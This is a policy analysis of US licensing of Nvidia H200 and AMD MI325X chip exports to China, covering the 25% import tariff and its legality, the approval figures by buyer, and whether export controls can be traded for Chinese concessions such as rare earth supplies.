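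Huang described the 25% as a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology," according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). It is hard to believe that the fee reflects the cost of inspection, because testing a sample of chips doesn't cost a quarter of the price of the whole shipment. He also said that Nvidia had never before paid the government a fee or a share of revenue. If he meant to include the H20 agreement, Nvidia never made a payment under that 15% deal.

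Members also asked about a hypothetical sale of Blackwell chips at the same 25%, and Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply." He called access to China "a big gift for us" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. With that much at stake, Nvidia can tolerate giving up a quarter of the revenue for the next exception too.

This account relies only on Huang's recollection, and he said repeatedly that he couldn't recall key details. The four lawmakers present were dissatisfied, and the White House Counsel's Office had sent his lawyers guidance beforehand. As a chief executive, he also has some reason to remember bargaining well. But the 15% and 25% figures match the public record, and only the opening demand of 50% depends on his word.

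### The rule of January 13, 2026

BIS turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later, allowing case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is close to both limits, with a bandwidth of about 6,000.

The B30A, the Blackwell version that Nvidia wanted to sell in China, fails the TPP test only because BIS counts its 4-bit performance. It would pass if BIS measured it at 8 bits, so a future official could allow a Blackwell chip by changing a technical note, without changing the TPP limit itself.

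The new treatment applies only to chips exported from the United States. Sales of the same chips to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial (Covington 2026). Factories abroad make most of these chips, so most would have to be imported into the United States first to qualify. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, and both the duty and the new export treatment took effect the next day.

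Nvidia can't expect a license to ship an H200 directly from a factory in Taiwan to a Chinese buyer, so it brings the chip to the United States and pays the duty on entry. An American laboratory tests the chip or others from the same batch, and Nvidia then exports it to China. The 25% share that Trump announced in December thus became a tariff, which bears on whether the charge is lawful. The proclamation exempts chips that help build up the American technology supply chain, so the duty may not apply to a chip that stays in an American data center.

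A tariff is based on a chip's value at import, whereas a revenue share is based on the price the Chinese customer pays. If a chip had a declared import value of $20,000 and sold for $25,000, the tariff would be $5,000, or 20% of the sale price. The company also owes the tariff before the chip reaches China, so it bears more of the risk if the sale falls through.

The rest of the rule lists what an applicant must certify or show, and several of these conditions protect American customers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and supply must be large enough that exports won't delay American orders. The exports also must not take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. BIS evidently read these conditions more loosely than Senator Warren did, or believed that the H200, by then an older chip, was no longer scarce.

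The volume cap counts American deliveries from a chip's first commercial shipments. Because it compares identical chips, TPP cancels out, and the cap allows one chip for China for every two delivered in the United States. To ship China 580,000 H200s, roughly the number BIS went on to license, Nvidia would need to have delivered 1.16 million to American customers. Covington describes the cap as applying to chips exported "under the license," which leaves some doubt about whether BIS adds separate licenses together. If it doesn't, exports under several licenses could each stay within the cap but together exceed it.

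Other conditions concern the buyer. The applicant must affirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. It must also affirm that nobody on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, is part of the deal or will get remote access. The recipient needs procedures for screening its own customers, and the applicant must describe the site's physical security. If the recipient rents out computing power, it may not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone the license doesn't cover. It also may not give forbidden users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

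The laboratory is the firmest of these safeguards, because it must be independent, be based in the United States and have no Chinese parent. It confirms what the chip is. It is harder to establish who uses the chip, and for that BIS relies mostly on statements from the exporter, which in turn relies on statements from the buyer. BIS can make inspections a condition of sale. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that buyers had to accept them but didn't say whether any had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington institute that opposed the sales.

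### From application to license

On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and before the rule came out, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to a single customer, the Chinese internet company Tencent.

The first licenses were slow to arrive. In early February the State Department was holding up H200 exports for a national security review, and Chinese customers were waiting to see the conditions before ordering, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). State normally has a say in these cases, so the delay suggests that other departments were taking part in the review even though the President had already announced the outcome.

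On February 25 Nvidia said it had a license to export a small number of H200s to China. The chips had to be inspected in the United States and were subject to the 25% duty. Nvidia still left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast because it wasn't clear whether Beijing would let the chips in, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported. A few days later US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, including AMD's MI325s, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

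In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals. Nvidia says the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. That timeline is a little hard to reconcile with the dates, because BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May 11, five months after Trump's announcement. Nvidia may have been counting its preparations or later licenses.

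Exporters of AI chips had also complained of the opposite problem, slow licensing. A Bloomberg investigation, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, found that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, approvals were taking months, and Kessler insisted on examining almost every application himself. Both accounts can be true, because an official who reviews nearly every application with a shrinking staff can move the ones he cares about quickly while others wait.

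An official who tells his staff to meet the 90-day limit is doing his job. The report would be much more serious if the staff had skipped checks or dropped objections to save time. A BIS spokesperson said that licensing decisions involve consultation among several agencies, which is generally true but doesn't address the claim about pressure inside BIS.

### What BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to publish licensing figures that would normally have stayed secret. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

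A BIS summary dated May 11, 2026 covers H200 and MI325X applications since December. Companies requested 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approved total is almost four times the number of chips in xAI's Colossus cluster in June 2025.

The approved chips include nearly 580,000 Nvidia H200s and about 300,000 AMD MI325Xs. AMD supplies a third of the chips but about 41% of the computing capacity, measured by total processing performance (TPP), because the MI325X has a higher TPP than the H200. News coverage still concentrated on Nvidia. Together, the approved chips have the computing capacity of roughly 976,000 H200s.

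BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, but that is weak evidence that it was strict. A company that expects officials to cut its request has good reason to ask for too much, and some of the remaining 2.6 million chips may have been in applications that BIS was still considering in May. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, nevertheless took the approved share as a sign that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly," according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

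The committee highlighted four buyers, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese companies it says work with the military. The approvals in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) break down as follows.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total | On the Pentagon's list when approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% | Yes, since January 2025 |
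| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | No, the Pentagon named it in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | Unclear |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% | Unclear |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% | Unclear |

The four firms designated as military companies account for 31% of the chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies got over 30%. But some buyers, including Alibaba, were designated only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report relayed by Inquisitr. Of the four, only Tencent, with 17% of the chips, was clearly on the list at the time.

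Tencent's case is still awkward for BIS, which approved the company while the Pentagon was publicly calling it a Chinese military company. BIS could do so without breaking the January rule, which excludes military end users as BIS defines them and companies on BIS's own Entity List. Covington's summary of the rule's conditions doesn't mention the Pentagon's list. An ally trying to work out which Chinese firms Washington considers dangerous would get conflicting signals from BIS and the Pentagon.

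Alibaba received exactly 75,000 chips, the reported limit per company, and Tencent received exactly twice as many. Officials may have counted Tencent's subsidiaries as separate buyers, raised the limit, or never adopted it. Someone was still restricting the numbers, because Tencent got only about a third of the chips that Nvidia had requested for it in that one December application.

Other details in the files raise doubts about the screening. The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD had a "low" rating for diversion risk. A rating that is the same for every application can't help distinguish safe buyers from dangerous ones. Some of Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. He did not say whether BIS had approved any sales through them.

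### What reached China

A license permits a sale but doesn't require one, so the approvals are better evidence of what Washington is willing to let China buy than of how much computing power China has gained.

As of May 11, the committee's files listed the licenses as "Approved, not shipped." On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips and called the quantity "trivial," as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. His testimony was the first official confirmation that deliveries had begun. By then BIS had approved about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

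Nvidia's figures were at first consistent with his account. In its quarterly report of August 26, the company said it had sold H200s to Chinese customers worth less than 1% of its data-center revenue. It also wrote off $400 million of excess H200 stock. BigGo Finance attributes the low sales partly to Beijing, which first blocked imports of the chip and then let in small quantities.

If American customers had been desperate for H200s, Nvidia could presumably have sold them the surplus at full price instead of writing it off. The write-off therefore supports the company's assurance that exports to China would not leave American buyers short, at least by the summer. It also weakens the suggestion that a ban costs Nvidia little because it can sell the same chips at home. That may be true of its newest products, but the chips China is allowed to buy are older and lose value while everyone waits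 for a decision.

The autumn figures are harder to reconcile. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia said on November 17 that sales of H200s and related products in China had brought in $2.4 billion in one quarter. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, or about a sixth of the H200s that BIS had licensed. The number would be lower if the related products include servers or networking equipment. Even half as many would be hard to call minimal, yet BigGo Finance still described actual sales that way in December. The size of the deliveries after July therefore remains uncertain.

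Two days after reporting those sales, Nvidia said that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China." The Commerce Department nevertheless continued to defend the January rule as the basis for its H200 decisions, and had not withdrawn its policy of considering such sales.

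## Is it lawful to charge for an export license, and how does the charge change incentives?

Nvidia owes the US government a 25% import tariff on every H200 it routes through the United States to China. The government uses a tariff because two laws appear to forbid charging for the export license directly. The tariff may get around both laws, but it gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it restricts on security grounds.

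### The two bans

The Export Clause in Article I of the Constitution reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress can't waive the clause, so if the charge is really an export tax, no statute can make it lawful.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court interprets the Export Clause to bar any tax that directly burdens exporting, even if the tax isn't on the goods themselves. The Court has struck down taxes on bills of lading (the shipping documents that accompany cargo) and on marine insurance for export voyages. But it allowed a tax on the entire net income of a company that mostly exported, because the tax didn't single out exports. The government may also charge a "user fee" for a service it provides. The fee has to roughly match the exporter's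 use of the service, and one based on the value of the goods is less likely to qualify.

The other ban is in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a license application. This covers even a modest fee to recover the cost of review. Congress could repeal this ban.

### The 15% that Nvidia didn't pay

The August 2025 deal for 15% of H20 revenue closely resembled a fee for a license. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky," even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

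The Export Clause was less of an obstacle to the H20 deal, because H20s went to China from Taiwan and some cases suggest that the clause covers only goods leaving American soil. The Supreme Court hasn't squarely decided this, as Vivian Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group for safe technology, acknowledges in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong nevertheless thinks both the 15% and the 25% charges are illegal.

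In late August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the payment (News Made Clear, *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales*, 2026). This fits Huang's testimony that Nvidia had never paid the government a share of revenue.

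The refusal probably cost the government little. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter it reported in November 2025, according to VectorShift, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. One Wall Street firm had estimated that the deal would raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center.

The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, links the refusal to the tariff through Representative Gregory Meeks's account of Teter's testimony. According to Meeks, Teter warned against paying the government directly, and the administration then devised the tariff.

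### How the tariff works

Nvidia brings each H200 from Taiwan to the United States, pays 25% of its declared value to customs on arrival, has it tested, and then exports it under a BIS license. The 25% charge comes from the President's proclamation of January 14, 2026, and the BIS rule doesn't mention it.

The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Commerce Department has to investigate first, and in this case it found that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign ones.

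The tariff covers very few products. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists two covered ranges: a total processing performance (TPP) of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The H200 falls in the first range and AMD's MI325X in the second. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 could get the same case-by-case review tariff-free. The gap has no obvious security reason, but it would make sense if officials started with the two products they expected to license.

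Most chips that stay in the country are exempt. The exemptions cover large American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products and government use, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. That mostly leaves chips bound for foreign customers, in China or elsewhere.

### Is the tariff legal?

The government's best argument is that Section 232 authorizes tariffs. The Supreme Court allowed license fees under it in 1976. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, and cited Section 232 as a law that does.

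But the President may use Section 232 only to adjust imports. Most H200s bound for China would never enter the United States if BIS didn't require it, so the government taxes imports that it requires. The Congressional Research Service notes that one could describe this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs." Defenders can answer that the tariff encourages companies to make export chips in the United States, because chips made there are exempt. That incentive is real but weak for an older chip already in production in Taiwan.

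Under ECRA, the dispute is over how broadly to read "in connection with" in the fee ban. Dong argues that separating the tariff from the license is "formal, not functional," because a company can't use the license without paying. The government can reply that the tariff comes from another statute and also applies to exports that need no license, such as an H200 that passes through the United States on its way to a close ally. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

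That reply creates a problem under the Export Clause. The more the tariff falls on exports in general, the less it looks like a license fee and the more it looks like an export tax. The H200s also leave from American soil, unlike the H20s. The government can say that it collects the money on import and that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use. But unless it actually applies to a good number of them, the Export Clause seems the most serious threat to the tariff. A court could decide the question by looking at who pays, without knowing the President's motives.

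Huang's descriptions of the charge don't help the government much. He called it a "licensing fee," which is close to what ECRA forbids. He also suggested that the money pays for inspection, but then the charge would have to qualify as a user fee, and a percentage of the chip's value probably doesn't. He testified that the charge was a regulation, "not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement." Courts look at how a tax works in practice, so these labels may not matter much.

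### Who could sue

Nvidia and AMD could challenge the tariff because they pay it, but they have little reason to, since the government might respond by refusing their licenses. Any other challenger would have to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the tariff causes and a court can fix.

Dong suggests many possible plaintiffs. Chinese chipmakers and American cloud companies could lose business to the newly licensed chips. American AI companies face Chinese competitors with more computing power, and other customers may wait longer for chips. She argues all of them can trace these injuries to the charge, because President Trump's statements suggest he would not have allowed the sales without it.

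If a court struck down the tariff but left the licenses in place, these plaintiffs would face the same competition from chips that would then cost Nvidia less to sell. To get a useful remedy, they would need to persuade the court that the licenses would be invalid without the charge.

States have a different argument, which is that they tax a share of Nvidia's net income and the tariff reduces that income. Suppose a state taxes profits at 9% and accounts for 10% of Nvidia's sales. A $1 billion tariff bill would cost the state $1 billion × 0.09 × 0.10, or $9 million. The government could answer that the state also taxes profits from China that Nvidia wouldn't have made without the licenses.

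ECRA also exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a plaintiff relying on the fee ban would have to show that BIS broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Dong thinks the ban qualifies, and constitutional claims can go ahead even if it doesn't.

Litigation has been modest so far. On the day of the tariff proclamation, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records about the payment deals (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Even if they win, the charge will remain. In November 2026, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the top Democrats on Congress's two tax-writing committees, opened an investigation into what they called an apparent unconstitutional export tax. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they told the Commerce Department to preserve its records.

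### How much money is involved

BIS had licensed about 580,000 H200s by May 2026. Their price in China isn't public, so assume $30,000 each, and assume that customs values them at the same price:

580,000 × $30,000 = $17.4 billion in sales

25% × $17.4 billion = $4.35 billion for the government

At $25,000 a chip, the government would get about $3.6 billion. Adding AMD's 300,000 licensed chips at $30,000 each would raise the total to about $6.6 billion.

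Actual receipts are much lower, because few of these chips have shipped. Customs statistics show $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November 2026, according to *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor 2026). Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and a critic of the President, estimates that Nvidia accounts for $600 million to $820 million of this. His lower figure equals 25% of the $2.4 billion in China sales Nvidia reported for one quarter. The rest of the tariffs might come from AMD, from exports to other countries, or from chips companies had imported but not yet sold.

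Taylor found no public accounting of how much the government collected or where the money went. He reports that the administration spent $300 million from a TikTok settlement on building projects in Washington. He offers no evidence that it spent chip tariff revenue this way, but officials would have a stronger interest in the revenue if they could spend it without going through Congress.

The sums are small for the government as a whole. The $4.35 billion is about a tenth of 1% of the fiscal gap from the 2025 budget bill, which the Tax Policy Center puts at $4.1 trillion. The incentive is clearer in a single decision. A license for 75,000 chips, the reported limit for one buyer, is worth about $560 million in tariffs if the buyer takes them all. By comparison, Congress gave BIS at least $10 million in its 2026 budget to enforce the AI chip controls.

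By August the limit had reportedly risen to 100,000 chips per company (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The extra 25,000 chips would bring in up to $190 million more from each buyer. An official who refuses them would give up this calculable revenue to avoid a harm that is hard to measure.

BIS's licensing staff don't keep the money, so they have little personal interest in it. The President and his cabinet have a stronger interest because they announce the deals and can point to the revenue. No public evidence shows that revenue decided a particular application.

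The government already had a financial interest in Nvidia's sales through the corporate income tax, but that tax doesn't favor sales to China. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so a $30,000 chip might cost $7,500 to make. If an American customer buys it, Nvidia earns $22,500 and owes $4,725 in tax at the 21% federal rate, ignoring other costs and deductions. If a Chinese customer buys it, the government gets $7,500 in tariffs and $3,150 in tax, for a total of $10,650. After tax, Nvidia keeps $17,775 from the American sale and $11,850 from the Chinese one.

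The tariff therefore gives Nvidia a reason to prefer American customers, as CSIS's *Export Controls* points out, but it gives the government a reason to prefer Chinese ones. Nvidia has that reason only if an American customer wants the chip at that price. For the surplus H200s that Nvidia wrote off in the summer, a taxed sale to China would have been better than no sale.

### Can a payment make up for a security risk?

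A common objection is that the charge does nothing for security. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) called the H20 decision "a clear case of either all-in or all-out." A 15% levy doesn't make the chip safer if it is too dangerous to sell, and if it is safe enough to sell, the levy only makes American companies less profitable.

A charge doesn't make a chip safer, but it can still help separate worthwhile sales from the others. Officials often face risks that are small or uncertain, and the standard economic approach to a harm worth tolerating for a large enough benefit is to tax it at its estimated cost. Suppose each chip does an expected $5,000 of damage to American security. With a $5,000 charge, a sale that benefits the buyer and seller by $12,000 still goes ahead, and one that benefits them by $3,000 doesn't.

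The 25% tariff is a poor version of such a tax. The rate is the same for a car company as for a firm that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Huang says the President settled it by haggling. The more capable chip did get the higher rate, roughly as one would expect from a charge based on risk, but nobody has published an estimate of the harm to justify either figure.

Without an estimate of the harm, the revenue can distort licensing decisions. A government that puts the harm at $5,000 a chip and sees no other benefit would refuse a free license, but might grant one that brings in $7,500. That could be a sensible trade if the $5,000 is a careful estimate, but officials who want the money can easily lower a figure that is only a guess. Spending the proceeds on inspections in China would reduce the risk of harm directly, but Congress would have to provide for that.

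A charge might also reduce the number of chips sold, but so far the limits on licenses have probably restricted Nvidia's sales more than the tariff has, since BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested. When a limit keeps sales below what buyers want, a moderate tax mostly changes who gets the money. Nvidia's margins are high enough that it would still want to sell every chip it could.

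If Nvidia raised its prices to cover the tariff, Chinese customers would buy fewer of its chips, but they would also have more reason to choose domestic ones. The Tax Policy Center noted of the H20 deal that an export tax makes American chips less competitive than in an open market. This works against Commerce Secretary Lutnick's goal of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The 25% charge makes the most sense as a way to raise money, since a lower limit would do more to deny China chips and removing the tariff would do more to keep China dependent on them.

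### A government stake in Nvidia

The government may soon have a broader interest in Nvidia's sales. On November 24, 2026, Trump told the *New York Post* that he had thought about taking a stake in the company and that it was "probably not too late" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of December 1, he had not raised the idea with Nvidia and the White House had not disclosed a size, price or timeline.

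There is plenty of precedent for the government taking a financial interest in private companies. It took a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025, and it now owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The effect of a 10% stake in Nvidia can be estimated with the same assumed price and costs, counting the government's share of after-tax profit as income:

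| What happens to the chip | Government's income now | With a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells it to an American customer | $4,725 | $6,503 |
| Nvidia sells it to China under license | $10,650 | $11,835 |
| Nvidia sells it abroad and a reseller smuggles it into China | $4,725 | $6,503 |

The tariff helps enforcement by giving the government a financial reason to stop smuggling. The government loses almost $6,000 when a Chinese buyer gets a smuggled chip instead of a licensed one. A stake would weaken that reason slightly and increase what the government earns from chips that smugglers later divert.

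As a shareholder, the government would also bear part of the cost of its own controls. After the government blocked the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia first estimated a charge of up to $5.5 billion and later recorded $4.5 billion. A 10% owner's share of the recorded charge would have been $450 million before tax. Fines and new restrictions could also reduce the value of the government's shares.

China currently accounts for a small part of that value. Sales of H200s and related products there made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter reported in November, and Nvidia assumed no data-center chip sales to China in its next forecast. But Huang estimates the Chinese market at $100 billion a year, which is more than a fifth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its recent pace. Reopening that market could make the government's shares much more valuable.

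Buying shares at the market price would be neither an export tax nor a license fee. But if Nvidia gave the government shares in return for licenses, the objections to the revenue deals would apply again. A stake could also lead to lawsuits from people with a clearer injury than most of Dong's candidate plaintiffs. An Intel investor sued the company's chief executive and Lutnick over the sale of Intel shares to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026).

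## Can chip controls be traded for other concessions and still keep their force?

The 25% charge on H200s raises money from Nvidia but requires nothing from the Chinese government. Washington has also made deals in which Beijing eased its own export controls, and deals in which Gulf states promised investment in exchange for chips. Some of these deals are easier to defend than a fee, because a country that trades away one control can still end up safer.

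### The case for bargaining

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only alongside a promise. Someone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convey that he won't shoot if the other person stops. Otherwise, the other person gains nothing by stopping. The same applies to export controls used as leverage. If Beijing expects American controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to offer anything for their removal.

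Suppose a control costs the target h, and the concession Washington wants would cost it c. Let p be the odds that the control stays if the target refuses, and a the odds that Washington lifts it if the target concedes. Refusing costs the target ph on average. Conceding costs c + (1 − a)h, because the control may stay anyway. The target does better to concede when

c < h(p + a − 1)

If h is 10 and both odds are 90%, the target should accept any demand that costs it less than 8. If a falls to 40% and the other odds stay at 90%, the limit falls to 3. If Washington can never lift the control, a is 0 and the right-hand side can't be positive, so the target should refuse even a trivial demand.

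A control on a particular chip also loses value as Chinese chips improve. If Huawei will match an older Nvidia chip in three years, Washington will by then get nothing for allowing its sale, so it may as well trade the permission now. This argument is much weaker for Nvidia's newest chips, which China is furthest from matching.

China supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, which the United States badly needs, and new sources elsewhere may take years to develop, as Gordon reports. When Beijing held back exports in 2025, it disrupted industries in the United States and Europe. A policy of never trading security controls would therefore have to include another way to supply American car and weapons factories with magnets until new sources are ready.

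Trading away something useful for security is fairly common. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave up missiles in arms control treaties, and few people concluded that the missiles had never had a military purpose.

### The case against

A government justifies a security control by claiming that certain goods are dangerous if certain users get them. If it drops the control in return for something else, either the claim was false or the government has decided to accept the danger.

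Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, said the H20 deal signaled that "American national security principles are negotiable for the right fee." Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth, told Gordon that the deal suggested that what companies could sell depended on political whim rather than careful estimates of Chinese military power. She called this "ruinous for a functioning export control regime."

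Some former officials also point out that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms, according to the Congressional Research Service. That refusal gave Beijing less to gain from inventing restrictions of its own to trade away. Once Washington starts trading controls for concessions, each government has a reason to create new controls to give up later.

Exceptions granted for little in return also lower p, because the target learns that it may get the goods without conceding. This makes the H20 and H200 sales a problem for supporters of bargaining. If Nvidia's money was the price, Beijing got access to better chips without giving up anything.

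### When each argument holds

Whether a control can be traded and keep its force depends largely on what the government said when it imposed it. If the government announced that the restriction would last until China resumed magnet exports, it keeps its word by lifting the restriction on those terms, and its next offer becomes more believable. If it said the restriction keeps dangerous technology from the Chinese military, lifting it in exchange for magnets leaves that danger in place. The government justified the October 2022 chip controls on military grounds and attached no list of demands, so they are poorly suited to bargaining.

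It also matters whether the concession is related to the risk. Missile treaties meet this condition because each side's cuts reduced the threat that the other side's missiles were meant to counter. Magnets for weapons factories are a reasonable trade for a small loss of control over technology, but soybeans aren't. Bargaining can also spread to unrelated matters. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, President Trump called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" with China, which worried officials in Taipei, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

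A government loses less by lifting a control if it can reimpose it later. Chip-design software needs updates and support, so a second ban would hurt again fairly soon, whereas chips that have already reached China would keep working. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese firms may stockpile when they expect a restriction, and if a suspension has a published end date, they know exactly how long they have to do so.

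The bargains of 2025 and 2026 meet these conditions unevenly.

| Bargain | What Washington gave | What it got | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | End of the license requirement for chip-design software | Renewed Chinese licensing of rare earth magnets | China announced wider controls in October 2025 |
| November 2025 truce | Lower tariffs and a pause in the subsidiaries rule | A pause in China's October controls, soybean purchases and action on fentanyl ingredients | Extended to January 10, 2027, with rare earth deliveries reportedly short |
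| May 2026 Beijing summit | No announced chip terms | Aircraft and farm purchases, and a promise to address rare earth shortages | Some farm purchases were behind by September |
| Gulf deals of 2025 | Access to advanced Nvidia chips | Investment pledges and security commitments | Washington began issuing licenses in autumn 2025 |

### Design software for magnets

In April 2025 China began requiring licenses for exports of several rare earths, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. In May BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, and by the end of the month the United States had also restricted exports of airplane parts and some chemicals. BIS dropped the software requirement in July in exchange for rare earth magnets.

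The exchange of chip-design software for magnets is the strongest example in favor of bargaining with China. The control hurt China because its chip designers rely on American software, and Washington lifted it promptly when Beijing moved to ease magnet exports. The few weeks of sales restrictions had cost the software companies little, and no ally had built a policy around them. American officials defended the exchange as necessary to get magnets for industries such as cars and defense.

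But Washington mostly regained the rare earth supply it had before April, and China kept its licensing system. On October 9 Beijing announced much broader controls. The next day Trump threatened to restrict exports of all "critical software" to China. He could evidently still use the software control as a threat after lifting it in July, but lifting it hadn't kept Beijing from using rare earths as leverage again.

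Talks can also weaken controls in ways that don't appear in any agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly held back other export control actions against China during the tariff negotiations. Such delays are hard to count among the concessions because outsiders seldom learn which restrictions officials were about to impose.

### The subsidiaries rule

The Entity List normally covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names, so a listed company may be able to buy through a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, was meant to fix this by extending the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties, directly or indirectly, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. BIS added the stakes together, so if one listed company owned 30% of a firm in Singapore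 and another owned 25%, the firm came under the rule.

China announced its expanded rare earth controls ten days later. At the end of October, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China would suspend the October controls worldwide in exchange for a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks.

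Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than BIS, announced the suspension in a television interview (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). It covered the whole rule, including affiliates of listed companies from countries other than China (Paul, Weiss, 2025). Washington therefore gave up more than a deal with China required, since a narrower suspension would have kept the loophole closed for those other companies.

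Whether this was a good trade depends on how much damage China's October controls would have done. They reached well beyond the United States, and China supplies most of the world's rare earths, so a defender of the trade can reasonably argue that a six-week-old compliance rule was a small concession. But BIS had introduced the rule to close a gap in its controls, not to bargain with it. Beijing got rid of the rule by withdrawing restrictions it had announced only after the rule appeared, which gave Chinese officials good grounds to conclude that retaliation works.

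Washington also received less than it had announced. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But China's April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting some rare earths in May 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). In September, American officials again said deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

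If Washington regarded the shortfall as a breach, it could have brought the Affiliates Rule back early or let the suspension lapse on schedule. Instead, Bessent announced on September 23 that the truce, due to expire on November 10, would run two more months. He wanted to see whether the two sides could make "a bigger deal," according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS then moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027.

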